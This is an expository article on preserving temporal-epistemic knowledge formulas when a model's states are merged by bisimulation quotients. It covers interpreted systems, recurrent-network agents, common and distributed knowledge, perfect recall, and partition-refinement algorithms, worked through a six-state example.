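# Preserving Knowledge Formulas Under Bisimulation Quotients of an Agent's States

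## Knowledge in a system of states, and what merging states can change

A knowledge formula is a statement about what an agent knows, written in the formal language of epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge. The agent may be a person, a process in a computer network, a robot or a neural network. Computer scientists use these formulas to state requirements on systems, such as that a receiver must come to know the message or that an eavesdropper must never learn it. To check a requirement, they describe the system as a collection of states with arrows between them and run a program called a model checker, which searches the collection for a violation.

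The obstacle to checking a model is that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables in the system's description. Lomuscio and Penczek (2007), in *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics*, report about 10^36 states for a small anonymity protocol with eight or so participants. A common remedy is to merge states that differ only in irrelevant detail and check the smaller model instead. But what an agent knows at one state depends on what is true at other states, so a merge can change a verdict (the answer, true or false, that a model gives for a formula at a state) at a state that seemed unrelated to the merge. A bisimulation quotient merges states under conditions strict enough to prevent this.

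### States, and what an agent can tell apart

The usual setting is the interpreted system. Several groups developed this kind of model independently in the 1980s, and *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) made it standard. Its basic unit is the global state, a complete description of the system at one moment, written as a tuple (e, l1, ..., ln), where e is the state of the environment and each l is the local state of one agent. The local state holds the information available to the agent at that moment, and the modeler decides what to put in it. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) offers the rule of thumb that it should include the local information the agent may use when choosing its actions.

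Fagin and colleagues describe change over time by a set of runs, each assigning a global state to every time 0, 1, 2, .... Cohen, Dam and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction in model checking multi-agent systems*, use a branching-time version, which is more convenient for merging because a merge acts directly on states and the transitions between them. A transition relation links each global state to the states that can follow it. A path is an infinite sequence of states, each with a transition to the next, and a state is reachable if some path from an initial state passes through it.

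Two reachable global states are indistinguishable to an agent if its local state is the same in both. The agent knows a formula φ at a state s, written K φ, if φ is true at every reachable state indistinguishable from s. If there are several agents, each has its own operator K, and these operators can be nested to express that one agent knows that another knows something.

The restriction to reachable states in this definition affects what an agent knows. Sergot (2008), in *'Interpreted Systems' and Epistemic Logic*, describes a standard example in which a sender transmits one bit over a line that may lose messages but never corrupts them. The sender has four local states (its bit is 0 or 1, and it has or has not received an acknowledgement), and the receiver has three (nothing yet, 0, or 1). The protocol reaches six of the twelve combinations. In one of the unreachable states, the sender's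 bit is 1 and the receiver has stored a 0. If K also ranged over that state, a receiver that had stored a 0 would not count as knowing that the bit is 0. Because K ranges only over reachable states, the receiver knows the bit as soon as it arrives. The sender does not yet know that the receiver has it, since the sender's local state would be the same if the line had lost the message.

### Adding time

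Three temporal operators are enough for most purposes. AX φ is true at a state if φ is true at every state that can come next, and EX φ if φ is true at some state that can come next. AG φ is true if φ holds now and at every later point on every path. EX φ is the same as ¬AX ¬φ, where ¬ stands for "not". A formula that combines these operators with K is a temporal-epistemic formula. Here is one, where p is any basic fact (an "atom") and the arrow stands for "if ... then":

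AG (K p → AX K p)

The formula means that the agent never forgets p. On every path, at every moment, if the agent knows p, then it will still know p at the next moment, whatever happens.

Practical requirements often mix knowledge with ignorance. In the anonymity protocol that Lomuscio and Penczek discuss, three cryptographers at dinner want to find out whether one of them has paid the bill, without exposing the payer. Roughly, the requirement is that if a cryptographer has not paid and the announcements at the table have odd parity, then at every next state she knows that one of the others paid but does not know which one. If the knowledge part (K) holds but the ignorance part (¬K) fails, the protocol has leaked the secret, so a merge that preserved only claims of knowledge would be of limited use here.

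### Knowledge as information

Under K, an agent can know something without computing it, storing it as a sentence or being able to report it. Fagin and colleagues call this notion of knowledge external, meaning that someone who reasons about the system ascribes the knowledge from outside. Moses illustrates this with a bedside lamp. A switch in the OFF position "knows" that the lamp is not lit. Whether a switch in the ON position knows that the lamp is lit depends on which runs the system contains, even though the switch itself is the same in every system. It knows this if nothing can ever fail, but not if the bulb has burnt out in one of the runs.

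It follows that whatever the agent knows is true, because every state is indistinguishable from itself. The agent also knows all logical consequences of what it knows, including those no one has worked out, because if φ and "φ implies ψ" hold at every state it cannot rule out, then so does ψ. And since K φ has the same truth value at all states that share a local state, the agent always knows whether it knows φ.

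Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, do not present this as the only correct reading of "knowledge". They remark that where knowledge should match what a processor can actually do, the definition has to take its computing power into account. For a neural network, the thin reading means that K p holds at an activation if that activation never occurs without p, whether or not the rest of the network uses that fact.

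### A recurrent network as an agent

A recurrent neural network takes its inputs one at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) models such networks acting in an environment, and the model fits the definitions above almost without change. When the environment is in state x, the agent receives an observation o(x). A function r takes the observation and the hidden state h and returns an action a and a new hidden state h′. The environment then moves to one of the states that x and a allow.

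The pair (x, h) is the global state, the activations h are the agent's local state, and one round of network update and environment response is a transition. The current observation also affects the action, so by Moses's rule of thumb it belongs in the local state. It is included if h covers the network's input activations as well as its hidden ones.

Hosseini and colleagues verify purely temporal claims whose atoms concern only the environment. They were not interested in reasoning about hidden states, though they note that the logic could trivially include them. The model already records h, so adding K only requires comparing h across reachable states.

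If the activations are the local state, the agent can forget. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the hidden state as a compressed representation of the history that depends on the previous hidden state and the current observation. Two different histories may compress to the same vector, and from then on the agent cannot tell them apart. In *What Can Machines Know?*, Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986) point out that an agent that never forgets in general needs unbounded memory, and they treat the finite-state machine as the typical machine that forgets.

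The main alternative is perfect recall, where the agent's knowledge depends on the whole sequence of its observations so far. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, uses it for monitors that watch a running system. Perfect recall suits an outside observer with a log, but a network has only its current activations and input when it acts, so the forgetful reading seems to fit better.

Real-valued activations create the opposite difficulty. If no two reachable global states share exactly the same activations, the agent can distinguish every state from every other, and K φ is true wherever φ is. The agent then counts as knowing everything about its environment, even if its activations differ only in the ninth decimal place. K becomes informative only after someone groups nearby activations into clusters, which already merges some of the agent's states.

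### Six states

A system with six states can show all this. The environment is a single bit that represents whether p is true, and it never changes during a run (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi make the same assumption about their environments). The agent's activation is one number. Its update rule changes 0.1 to 0.5 and leaves every other value unchanged. All six states are initial and therefore reachable.

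| State | Environment | Activation | Next state | Other states the agent cannot tell from it | K p | K ¬p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | p | 0.1 | s3 | none | true | false |
| s2 | p | 0.2 | s2 | none | true | false |
| s3 | p | 0.5 | s3 | s4 | false | false |
| s4 | ¬p | 0.5 | s4 | s3 | false | false |
| s5 | ¬p | 0.9 | s5 | none | false | true |
| s6 | ¬p | 1.0 | s6 | none | false | true |

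The last two columns follow from the definition. Activations 0.1 and 0.2 occur only at s1 and s2 respectively, and p is true at both states, so the agent knows p at both. Activation 0.5 occurs at s3, where p is true, and at s4, where it is false, so the agent knows neither p nor ¬p at either state. At s5 and s6, the activation occurs only where p is false, so the agent knows ¬p. In *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015) distinguish knowing that p from knowing whether p, which means K p or K ¬p. The agent knows whether p at every state except s3 and s4.

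The formula about never forgetting is false at s1 because the agent knows p there but not one step later, at s3, although p is still true. With perfect recall, the agent would still know p at s3, since the sequence 0.1, 0.5 can only have started at s1. Whether the agent knows p at s3 also depends on s4 being in the system. No other state leads to s4, so if s4 were not an initial state, it would be unreachable, and the agent would know p at s3 with the same activation and update rule.

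### Merging states

A quotient is the model formed by sorting the states into classes and treating each class as a single state. An arrow runs from class A to class B when some state in A leads to some state in B, and a class keeps an atom such as p only if its members agree on it. Cohen and colleagues build the quotient agent by agent, by sorting each agent's local states into classes and replacing every local state with its class. Two states in the smaller model are still indistinguishable to an agent when its local state is the same in both, but that local state is now a class. For a network, these classes are clusters of activations.

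Suppose we cluster two activations at a time in the six-state example and leave the environment bit unchanged. Clustering 0.9 with 1.0 merges s5 and s6, which leaves five states and preserves the truth values of K p and K ¬p at every state. Clustering 0.2 with 0.5 instead merges s2 and s3. The merged state shares its cluster with s4, where p is false, so the agent no longer knows p at the merged state, although it knew p at s2.

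Clustering 0.2 with 0.9 merges no global states, because s2 and s5 differ in the environment bit, so the model still has six states. But the agent can no longer tell s2 from s5, so it no longer knows p at s2 or ¬p at s5. The number of states a clustering removes is therefore a poor guide to how much knowledge the agent loses.

Clustering 0.1 and 0.2 merges s1 with s2. Both K columns stay the same, since p is true at both states and neither activation occurs with ¬p. But AX K p is false at s1, whose only successor is s3, and true at s2, whose only successor is itself. The merged state has arrows to itself and to s3, so AX K p is false there, which changes its truth value for s2. Different arrows would not fix this, because AX K p has only one truth value at the merged state and so cannot match both s1 and s2.

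Which merges, then, leave the verdicts unchanged, and for which formulas?

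## Bisimulation for knowledge and time: which formulas it preserves

Merging states preserves the truth value of every formula if a bisimulation relates each state to its merged counterpart. A bisimulation is a relation between states in which any two related states agree on the atoms, and every step from either one has a corresponding step from the other such that the resulting states are also related. The operators in the formulas determine which steps count. If the formulas are only about knowledge, a step leads from a state to any state that the agent cannot distinguish from it. If they are also about time, transitions count as steps too.

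### The conditions for knowledge alone

Take two models M and M′ with the same atoms and the same agents. They may be one and the same model, in which case the definition compares states within it. A relation Z between the states of M and the states of M′ is an epistemic bisimulation if three conditions hold whenever Z relates s to s′:

- Atoms: the same atoms are true at s and at s′.
- Forth: for every agent and every state t in M that the agent cannot tell from s, some state t′ in M′ exists that the agent cannot tell from s′, and Z relates t to t′.
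- Back: for every agent and every state t′ in M′ that the agent cannot tell from s′, some state t in M exists that the agent cannot tell from s, and Z relates t to t′.

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues define two states as bisimilar if some bisimulation relates them. *Abstraction for Epistemic Model Checking of Dining Cryptographers-based Protocols* (Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden, 2010) uses a slightly more flexible version that imposes the bisimulation conditions only for a chosen set of atoms and agents. The smaller model can therefore drop any variable that does not appear in the requirement.

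Whether Z may relate s to s′ depends on which other pairs Z contains, so one writes down a whole candidate relation and checks every pair in it. *Cayley Structures and Common Knowledge* (Canavoi and Otto, 2019) explains the same idea as a game between two players, with one marker on s and another on s′. In each round, the challenger moves either marker one step, and the defender must move the other marker by a step of the same kind. The defender loses as soon as the two marked states differ on an atom. The states are bisimilar exactly when the defender can keep going forever.

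In the six-state example, the relation containing only the pair (s1, s2) is an epistemic bisimulation. The atom p is true at both states, and the agent can distinguish each of them from every other state, so the challenger's only move is to stay at the current state.

### Adding transitions

A temporal-epistemic bisimulation satisfies the forth and back conditions for transitions as well as for indistinguishability relations. If s leads to t, then s′ leads to some t′ such that Z relates t to t′, and the same holds with the models exchanged. In the game, the defender must answer a transition with a transition, and a step along one agent's indistinguishability relation with a step along the same agent's relation. *Verification of Agent-Based Artifact Systems* (2013) imposes the same requirement on systems whose states contain data.

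These conditions give a test for clusterings. Let M be the concrete model, let M′ be the model made of classes, and let Z relate each state to its class. If class members agree on their atoms, the atoms condition holds. Forth holds automatically, because two states with the same local state fall in the same cluster, and because the smaller model has an arrow wherever some member has one. So everything depends on back, which makes two demands of every state s:

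- If the class of s shares its cluster with another class, the agent must be unable to tell s itself from some member of that other class.
- If the class of s has an arrow to another class, s itself must lead to some member of that class.

All three harmful clusterings in the six-state example violate the bisimulation conditions. If we cluster 0.2 with 0.9, s2 shares a cluster with s5, but in the concrete model the agent can tell s2 from every other state. If we cluster 0.2 with 0.5, the merged state shares a cluster with s4, and again s2 has no matching link. Clustering 0.1 with 0.2 meets the condition on clusters but produces an arrow to s3 that s2 does not have.

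### Why bisimilar states get the same verdicts

If a temporal-epistemic bisimulation Z relates s to s′, then every formula built from atoms with "not", "and", K, AX and AG has the same truth value at s and s′. The proof is by induction on the structure of the formula. We assume that the claim holds for φ at every pair in Z, then show that it holds for each formula made from φ by one more operator.

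Bisimilar states agree on atoms by the atoms condition. If two states agree on φ and on ψ, they also agree on ¬φ and on "φ and ψ".

For K φ, suppose first that K φ is true at s. Let t′ be any state that the agent cannot tell from s′. By the back condition, there is a state t that the agent cannot tell from s, and Z relates t to t′. Since K φ is true at s, φ is true at t, and so by the induction hypothesis φ is true at t′. Since t′ was arbitrary, K φ is true at s′.

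Suppose that K φ is true at s′, and let t be any state that the agent cannot tell from s. By the forth condition, there is a state t′ that the agent cannot tell from s′, and Z relates t to t′. Since K φ is true at s′, φ is true at t′. By the induction hypothesis, φ is then also true at t. Hence K φ is true at s.

So the back condition transfers knowledge from M to M′, and the forth condition transfers it from M′ to M. If M′ is the smaller model, the forth condition alone guarantees that whatever the agent knows in M′, it also knows in the original model M. A later section uses this one-way guarantee. The proof applies the induction hypothesis to t and t′, not to s and s′, which is why a bisimulation has to satisfy the conditions at every pair it contains.

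The argument for AX is the same, with transitions in place of indistinguishability. For AG φ, suppose AG φ is true at s, and let t′ be any state reachable from s′ in finitely many steps. Applying the back condition once for each step gives a path from s to a state t that Z relates to t′. Since φ is true at t, it is also true at t′. The same method matches infinite paths state by state, so the result extends to operators such as "eventually" and "until".

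Because the language includes negation, bisimilar states also agree on claims of ignorance (¬K φ) and on claims that some next state satisfies φ (EX φ). Merging bisimilar states therefore preserves the anonymity requirement of the dining cryptographers.

### Both kinds of step in one relation

In the six-state example, matching only transitions or only indistinguishability is not enough. The table below compares four pairs of states with the same atoms. The second column shows whether the states in each pair are bisimilar when only transitions count, the third whether they are bisimilar when only indistinguishability counts, and the fourth whether a single relation linking them satisfies all the conditions.

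| Pair | Transitions only | Indistinguishability only | Both | Formula with different truth values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1, s2 | yes | yes | no | AX K p |
| s2, s3 | yes | no | no | K p |
| s4, s5 | yes | no | no | K ¬p |
| s5, s6 | yes | yes | yes | none |

The states s1 and s2 are epistemically bisimilar, so they agree on every formula built from atoms, "not", "and" and K. They still differ on AX K p, because s1 leads to s3, where the agent no longer knows p. One relation matches the transitions of s1 and s2, and another matches their indistinguishability, but no single relation does both. To match the transition from s1 to s3, such a relation would have to pair s3 with s2, and those two states do not match on indistinguishability.

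Comparing only what can happen next would miss the difference between s2 and s3. Each state leads only to itself, and p is true in both, so no purely temporal formula separates them. But the agent cannot tell s3 from s4, where p is false. No path connects s3 and s4 in either direction, so a program that explored only the future of s3 would never find s4 and would wrongly report that the agent knows p.

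K ranges over states that other runs reach, possibly from other initial states, so the comparison has to cover all the reachable states of both models, and only those. The choice of initial states can greatly affect the size of the smallest quotient that preserves every formula. In the example, only s5 and s6 are bisimilar, so this quotient has five states. If s4 were not initial, s1, s2 and s3 would all be bisimilar, and two states would be enough.

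Some models avoid the problem by storing what the agent considers possible inside each state. In *A process algebraic framework for multi-agent dynamic epistemic systems*, Aldini (2024) gives every state its own relation between possible worlds, and K depends only on that relation. Other runs then don't affect knowledge, but the modeler has to specify how each action changes what each agent can tell apart, which in an interpreted system follows from the local states.

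### When states satisfy the same formulas

The invariance result has a converse for image-finite models, where each state has only finitely many next states and each agent confuses it with only finitely many others. In these models, two states that satisfy the same formulas are bisimilar. Every finite model is image-finite. Aldini proves the equivalence for his own image-finite models, and the usual argument also works for interpreted systems.

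The proof shows that the relation "satisfies the same formulas" is a bisimulation. The atoms condition is immediate. For the forth condition, suppose that s and s′ satisfy the same formulas and that the agent cannot tell s from t. Let t1′, ..., tn′ be all the states that the agent cannot tell from s′, and suppose that none of them satisfies the same formulas as t. Then for each ti′ there is a formula φi that is true at t and false at ti′. Let φ be the conjunction of φ1, ..., φn. Since φ is true at t, the agent cannot rule it out at s, so ¬K ¬φ is true at s. But φ is false at every ti′, so K ¬φ is true at s′. This contradicts the assumption that s and s′ satisfy the same formulas. The back condition follows by exchanging the models, and the argument for transitions uses EX φ in place of ¬K ¬φ.

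The finiteness condition ensures that φ is a formula, since formulas cannot contain infinite conjunctions. Without it, the converse can fail. Suppose the agent can tell all states apart, so that K φ is equivalent to φ. Suppose also that for every number n, the state r has a successor from which p stays true for n more steps and then becomes false forever. Let r′ have the same successors plus one more, from which p stays true forever. A formula with n nested AX operators depends only on the next n steps, and over those steps the extra branch of r′ matches the longer branches of r. So r and r′ agree on every formula built from K and AX.

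However, they are not bisimilar, because the challenger can move to the endless branch, and the defender must answer with a branch on which p eventually becomes false. The formula EX AG p does separate them, since it is true only at r′.

In a finite model, K and AX are enough to distinguish any two states that are not bisimilar, and adding AG does not distinguish any more pairs. Merging states that are not bisimilar therefore always changes the truth value of some formula. So the quotient that merges all bisimilar states is the smallest model that preserves every formula. The next section explains how to compute it.

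First-order logic can talk about states directly, using "for every state", "for some state" and "is the same state as". It can express, for instance, that the agent confuses the present state with at least one other. A bisimulation need not preserve this property, because the quotient may merge two indistinguishable states into one. By van Benthem's theorem, bisimulation preserves a first-order formula about a single state exactly when the formula is equivalent to a modal formula (one built from atoms, "not", "and" and operators such as K and AX). So adding first-order properties to the language gives a modeler no new properties that every bisimulation preserves.

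As *Characterization and definability in modal first-order fragments* (2010) explains, the proof avoids the finiteness condition by using infinite models, called saturated, in which states that satisfy the same formulas are always bisimilar. The theorem does not transfer automatically to narrower classes of models. Canavoi and Otto report that Rosen proved a version for finite models, and that another version covers models in which every relation is an equivalence relation, as indistinguishability is. They note that no algorithm can decide whether bisimulation preserves a given first-order formula.

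First-order logic cannot express AG, because AG involves paths of any length. A theorem by Janin and Walukiewicz covers such operators by using monadic second-order logic instead, which can also quantify over sets of states. It shows that the monadic second-order formulas preserved by bisimulation are exactly those equivalent to formulas of the modal μ-calculus, which extends modal logic with fixed points and can define AG. Canavoi and Otto describe whether this theorem holds for finite models as a prominent open problem.

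### Common knowledge

A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone in the group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A formula φ is common knowledge at a state s if φ is true at every state reachable from s in finitely many steps, where each step goes between two states that some member of the group cannot tell apart.

Bisimulation preserves common knowledge. As with AG, any chain in one model can be matched in the other, one link at a time, using the forth or back condition. Bisimilar states therefore agree on every formula built from K and the common knowledge operator C, as van Ditmarsch and colleagues state in their preservation theorem.

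The chains may have to be long. In one of their examples, a message arrives either immediately or after one second, and the receiver does not know in advance that it is coming. Suppose it is sent and arrives at time 0. The receiver cannot rule out that it was sent at time −1. If it had been, the sender could not have ruled out that it arrived at −1, and then the receiver could not have ruled out that it was sent at −2, and so on. So there is no number m for which it is common knowledge that the message was sent at time −m or later, and a chain that shows this for a given m takes 2m + 1 steps.

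Canavoi and Otto draw the general conclusion that one step along the relation for common knowledge corresponds to finitely many steps along the relations of individual agents, with no fixed bound on their number. A relation that matches states for only a limited number of steps can therefore preserve formulas with K up to some nesting depth and still fail to preserve formulas with C.

### Distributed knowledge

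Bisimulation does not preserve distributed knowledge, which is what a group knows if its members' information is pooled. *Resolving Distributed Knowledge* (Ågotnes and Wáng, 2016) describes it as the knowledge of someone who can tell two states apart whenever at least one member of the group can. Formally, D φ is true at s if φ is true at every state that no member of the group can tell apart from s. For a group of one, D is the same as K.

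Van Ditmarsch and colleagues show the failure with two models, M and N. In M, p is true at s and false at t, and neither agent a nor agent b can tell the two states apart. N has four states. *Knowledge and simplicial complexes* (2020) presents a model of this kind as a square with p true at two opposite corners. Along each side, exactly one agent cannot tell the two corners apart, and the agents alternate around the square.

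One way to obtain N is to give each agent a private bit and let p mean that the two bits are equal:

| State of N | a's bit | b's bit | p | a cannot tell it from | b cannot tell it from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0 | 0 | true | t1 | t2 |
| t1 | 0 | 1 | false | s1 | s2 |
| s2 | 1 | 1 | true | t2 | t1 |
| t2 | 1 | 0 | false | s2 | s1 |

A bisimulation relates s to s1 and s2, and t to t1 and t2. Related states agree on p. The forth and back conditions hold because, at every state of either model, each agent has one alternative where p is true and one where it is false. The models therefore agree on all formulas built from K and C.

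But they differ on D p. In N, s1 is the only state that neither agent can distinguish from s1, so D p is true there because anyone who sees both bits can compare them. In M, neither agent can distinguish s from t, so D p is false at s. Putting both of a's local states into one cluster and both of b's into another turns N into M. This clustering preserves everything each agent knows alone but loses all their distributed knowledge about p.

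Requiring the forth and back conditions for groups as well as for individual agents fixes this problem. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues call the result a group bisimulation. They define a step as belonging to a group if the group's members are exactly the agents who cannot distinguish the two states it connects. M and N do not meet this requirement, because the step from s to t belongs to the group of both agents, but in N the only step from s1 that belongs to that group leads back to s1.

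Collective bisimulation requires only that every member of the group be unable to tell the two ends apart, whether or not agents outside the group can. Wang and Fang (2026), in *Uniform Interpolation in Distributed Knowledge Modal Logics*, trace it to work by Roelofsen in 2007 and show that it is enough to preserve K, D and C.

*A Logic for Global and Local Announcements* (2017) points out that the exact version implies the inclusive one. The exact version also rules out some harmless merges. Suppose a model has two states with the same atoms, and b can tell them apart but a cannot. Merging them changes no formula about K, D or C, but the exact version forbids it because the merged state has no step that belongs to a alone. The inclusive version is therefore the better choice for making models smaller.

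Another remedy is to add atoms for the bits. Then s1 and s2 differ on their atoms, so no bisimulation can relate them. This suggests that the original models could not be separated because the agents in N have information that the language of K cannot express. Galimullin and Kuijer (2025), in *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge*, discuss an alternative definition, on which a group has distributed knowledge of φ only if φ follows from formulas without D that its members know. Bisimilar states agree on those formulas, so an ordinary bisimulation preserves distributed knowledge in this sense. On this definition, the group does not have distributed knowledge of p at s1. The definition by intersection is more common. It also seems the natural one if an observer can read several networks' activations side by side, since the observer does not depend on what the networks could express to one another.

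### Agents that remember their history

With perfect recall, an agent's knowledge depends on the history, the finite sequence of states up to now. *Changing Observations in Epistemic Temporal Logic* (Barrière, Maubert and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual synchronous definition, under which an agent cannot tell two histories apart if they have the same length and their states at each position look the same to the agent.

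Formulas are then true or false at histories, and a formula may have no truth value at a state alone. In the six-state example, whether the agent knows p at s3 depends on where the run began. A relation between states cannot capture this difference, so the bisimulation has to relate histories. *A Hennessy-Milner Theorem for ATL with Imperfect Information* (Belardinelli, Dima and colleagues, 2020) defines such a relation for a logic about what groups of agents can bring about.

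The conditions on states also fail to transfer because they match only forward steps. Under the formal definition in *Characterizing perfect recall using next-step temporal operators* (2010), if an agent with synchronous perfect recall cannot tell two histories apart now, it could not tell them apart one step earlier either. A matching history must therefore be indistinguishable at every earlier moment as well as at the last.

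Perfect recall can also make states match that otherwise would not. With perfect recall, an agent that starts at s1 knows p forever, just like one that starts at s2, so the two starting points are bisimilar as histories. Barrière and colleagues describe two models that differ only in whether an agent can tell two late states apart. The agent can tell apart the states that precede them, so with perfect recall the difference has no effect, and the same formulas about knowledge and time hold in both models.

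With a single agent, a finite model is still enough. Barrière and colleagues show that it suffices to track the current state and the information set, the set of states the agent considers possible given everything it has observed. A system with n states has at most n × 2^n such pairs. The six-state example produces only seven, which fall into four classes, one fewer than without memory.

With two agents, a finite quotient may not exist. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues describe Ann and Bob, who arrange a dinner by e-mail. Each message that arrives adds a layer of knowledge: Bob knows about the dinner, then Ann knows that he knows, and so on. Four states are enough to model a version of this exchange:

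- There is no dinner, and nobody ever writes.
- The dinner is on, and Ann writes next.
- The dinner is on, and Bob writes next.
- The dinner is on, but a message has been lost, and nobody writes again.

The system starts in one of the first two states, and Ann knows which. In each round, the message either arrives or is lost, and each agent sees only the messages that arrive for them. Let p mean that the dinner is on. After n messages have arrived without a loss, the formula with n copies of "everyone knows that" in front of p is true, but the formula with n + 1 copies is false. Loss-free histories with different numbers of arrivals therefore satisfy different formulas and belong to different classes. Since n has no upper limit, there are infinitely many classes.

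A finite model still suffices for formulas with a limited number of nested K operators. Barrière and colleagues use information sets nested to the required depth. The bound on running time gains another exponential with each additional level of nesting. For agents without memory, the same kind of checking needs only space polynomial in the size of the input.

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) cites a proof that, with perfect recall, no algorithm can check all formulas that contain "until" and common knowledge. It follows that no algorithm can produce a finite bisimulation quotient for every system with perfect recall, because bisimulation preserves both operators and a program can check them on any finite model. *Model-checking an Epistemic μ-calculus with Synchronous and Perfect Recall Semantics* (Bozianu, Dima and Enea, 2012) recovers a finite construction by restricting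 the language so that no formula can express common knowledge. Belardinelli and colleagues prove that, for their strategic logic, no algorithm can even decide whether two given finite systems are bisimilar in their history-based sense.

None of this affects an agent whose knowledge depends only on its current local state. If such a system has finitely many states, its quotient is also finite, and an algorithm can compute it.

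## Computing the smallest model that preserves every formula

For a finite model, the smallest model that preserves every formula has one state for each class of bisimilar states. The union of all bisimulations from the model to itself is also a bisimulation, because the steps from each pair of states can be matched within the bisimulation the pair came from. This largest bisimulation relates two states exactly when they are bisimilar. It is an equivalence relation, and so divides the states into classes, because every state is bisimilar to itself, the reverse of a bisimulation is a bisimulation, and composing two bisimulations gives another.

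### The quotient

Let M be the concrete model restricted to its reachable states, and let [s] be the class of all states in M bisimilar to s. These classes are the states of the quotient, and each keeps the atoms of its members. *Better Bounded Bisimulation Contractions* (Bolander and Burigana, 2024) applies the usual rule to every relation: [s] is related to [t] if some member of [s] is related to some member of [t]. Here, the relations are the transitions and each agent's indistinguishability relation. For an interpreted system, we also make a class initial if it contains an initial state.

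The definition requires only one member of [s] to have a step into [t], but if one member has such a step, they all do. If s has the step and s′ is bisimilar to s, then s′ has a matching step, which also ends in [t]. The relation that links each state to its class therefore satisfies the back condition, the only bisimulation condition that merging states with the same atoms can violate. By the invariance theorem, each state satisfies the same formulas as its class.

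Indistinguishability remains an equivalence relation in the quotient. It inherits reflexivity and symmetry from M. For transitivity, suppose the agent cannot tell class A from class B, or B from C. Then for any state a in A, the agent cannot tell a from some b in B, and it cannot tell b from some c in C. Since indistinguishability is transitive in M, the agent cannot tell a from c, and so cannot tell A from C.

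With an arbitrary merge, this argument can fail at b, because b may have no link to C even though another member of B has one. If we defined indistinguishability between merged states in the same way, it might no longer be transitive, and the agent could then know a fact without knowing that it knows it.

### Why no smaller model will do

Let N be any model bisimilar to M, and let Z be a bisimulation that relates every state of M to some state of N and every state of N to some state of M. If Z relates both s and s′ to the same state n of N, then s and s′ are bisimilar, because composing Z with its converse gives a bisimulation that relates s to s′. Each state of N therefore corresponds to exactly one bisimilarity class of M. Every class corresponds to at least one state of N, so N has at least as many states as the quotient.

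If N has as many states as the quotient, the correspondence is one-to-one. Because Z matches atoms and steps in both directions, N is then the quotient with its states renamed. The comparison leaves out unreachable states because adding them to N changes no verdict. An even smaller model can be enough if only formulas with limited nesting matter, and a later section covers that case.

Bisimilar models can have quotients that differ only in the names of their states, which is inconvenient for programs that compare many quotients. Epistemic planners, for example, search for a sequence of actions that brings about a desired state of knowledge. Their models can grow quickly with each action, so they typically replace each new model with its quotient. *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Burigana and Montali, 2024) describes an ordered version of the algorithm below that gives bisimilar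 models identical quotients. A planner can then detect a situation it has already explored by checking whether two quotients are identical, without a separate bisimilarity test.

### Partition refinement

The standard way to find the classes is to start with blocks that are too large and split them only when necessary:

1. Put two states in the same block if the same atoms are true at both.
2. Choose a block B and a relation, either the transitions or one agent's indistinguishability. In every block, separate the states that have a step into B from the states that have none.
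3. Repeat step 2 with other choices until no choice splits any block.

In the six-state example, the procedure runs as follows:

| Blocks | Relation that splits them | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| {s1, s2, s3}, {s4, s5, s6} | indistinguishability | The agent cannot tell s3 from s4, but it can tell every other state from all states in the other block. |
| {s1, s2}, {s3}, {s4}, {s5, s6} | transitions | s1 leads to s3, while s2 leads only to itself. |
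| {s1}, {s2}, {s3}, {s4}, {s5, s6} | none | s5 and s6 lead only to themselves, and the agent can tell both from every state in the other blocks. |

The result has five classes. With transitions alone, the procedure would stop at the two blocks in the first row, and with indistinguishability alone, it would stop at the four blocks in the second.

Each split also provides formulas that separate the states. The first split provides K p and K ¬p, and the second provides AX K p. A modeler who expected two states to merge can use these formulas to find out why they did not.

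The procedure ends because each split adds a block and there cannot be more blocks than states. When it ends, the relation of being in the same block is a bisimulation, because states in a block satisfy the same atoms, and if one of them has a step into some block, so do all the others.

We must still show that the procedure never separates bisimilar states. At the start, bisimilar states share a block because they agree on atoms. Suppose they still share blocks at some later point, and s has a step to a state t in block B. Any state bisimilar to s has a matching step to a state bisimilar to t, and that state is also in B. So the next split keeps bisimilar states together, and the final blocks are exactly the classes of bisimilar states.

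### Running time

Let n be the number of states and m the total number of steps along all relations. An early method by Kanellakis and Smolka takes time at most proportional to m × n. A method by Paige and Tarjan reduces this to m × log n, as Groote, Martens and de Vink (2022) explain in *Lowerbounds for Bisimulation by Partition Refinement*. *Computing markings for fuzzy minimax nets over the Gödel structure* (2026) gives the bound as (m + n) log n, which grows at the same rate here because every state has at least one step.

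The method saves time when splitting a block by leaving the largest part in place and moving only the smaller parts to new blocks. A state that moves ends up in a block at most half as large as its old one, so in a model with n states it can move at most log₂ n times, or about 20 times if there are a million states. The method re-examines the steps into a state only about that often. It also counts how many steps each state has into the old block, which shows whether any of them lead to the part left behind.

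Groote and colleagues prove that no method based on partition refinement can do better in general, because on some families of systems any such method takes time proportional to (m + n) log n. Paige, Tarjan and Bonic found a different, linear-time method for deterministic systems with only one kind of step. But a model of knowledge and time has at least two kinds, and Groote and colleagues show that adding the linear method's idea to partition refinement does not lower the bound for systems with two kinds of step.

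In models of knowledge, m can be very large because it includes every pair of states that an agent cannot tell apart. If 10,000 global states share a local state, they form 100 million such pairs. To avoid listing them, we can add a node for each local state and link it in both directions to the global states that contain it, which takes only 20,000 links. Each agent's local-state nodes start together in a separate block. Two of these nodes end up in the same block exactly when they link to the same classes of global states, so adding the nodes doesn't change those classes.

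The number of states is usually a bigger problem. According to Dehnert, Katoen and Parker, the main drawback of these algorithms is that they typically need the entire reachable state space. This is hard to avoid when checking knowledge formulas, because a single unexplored state may be the one that keeps the agent from knowing p, as s4 does at s3.

### From classes back to local states

Partition refinement groups global states, but model checkers for agents usually require a separate description of each agent, with its local states, the actions available in each, and a rule for how the local state changes. To use such a tool on the quotient, we have to recover local states from it.

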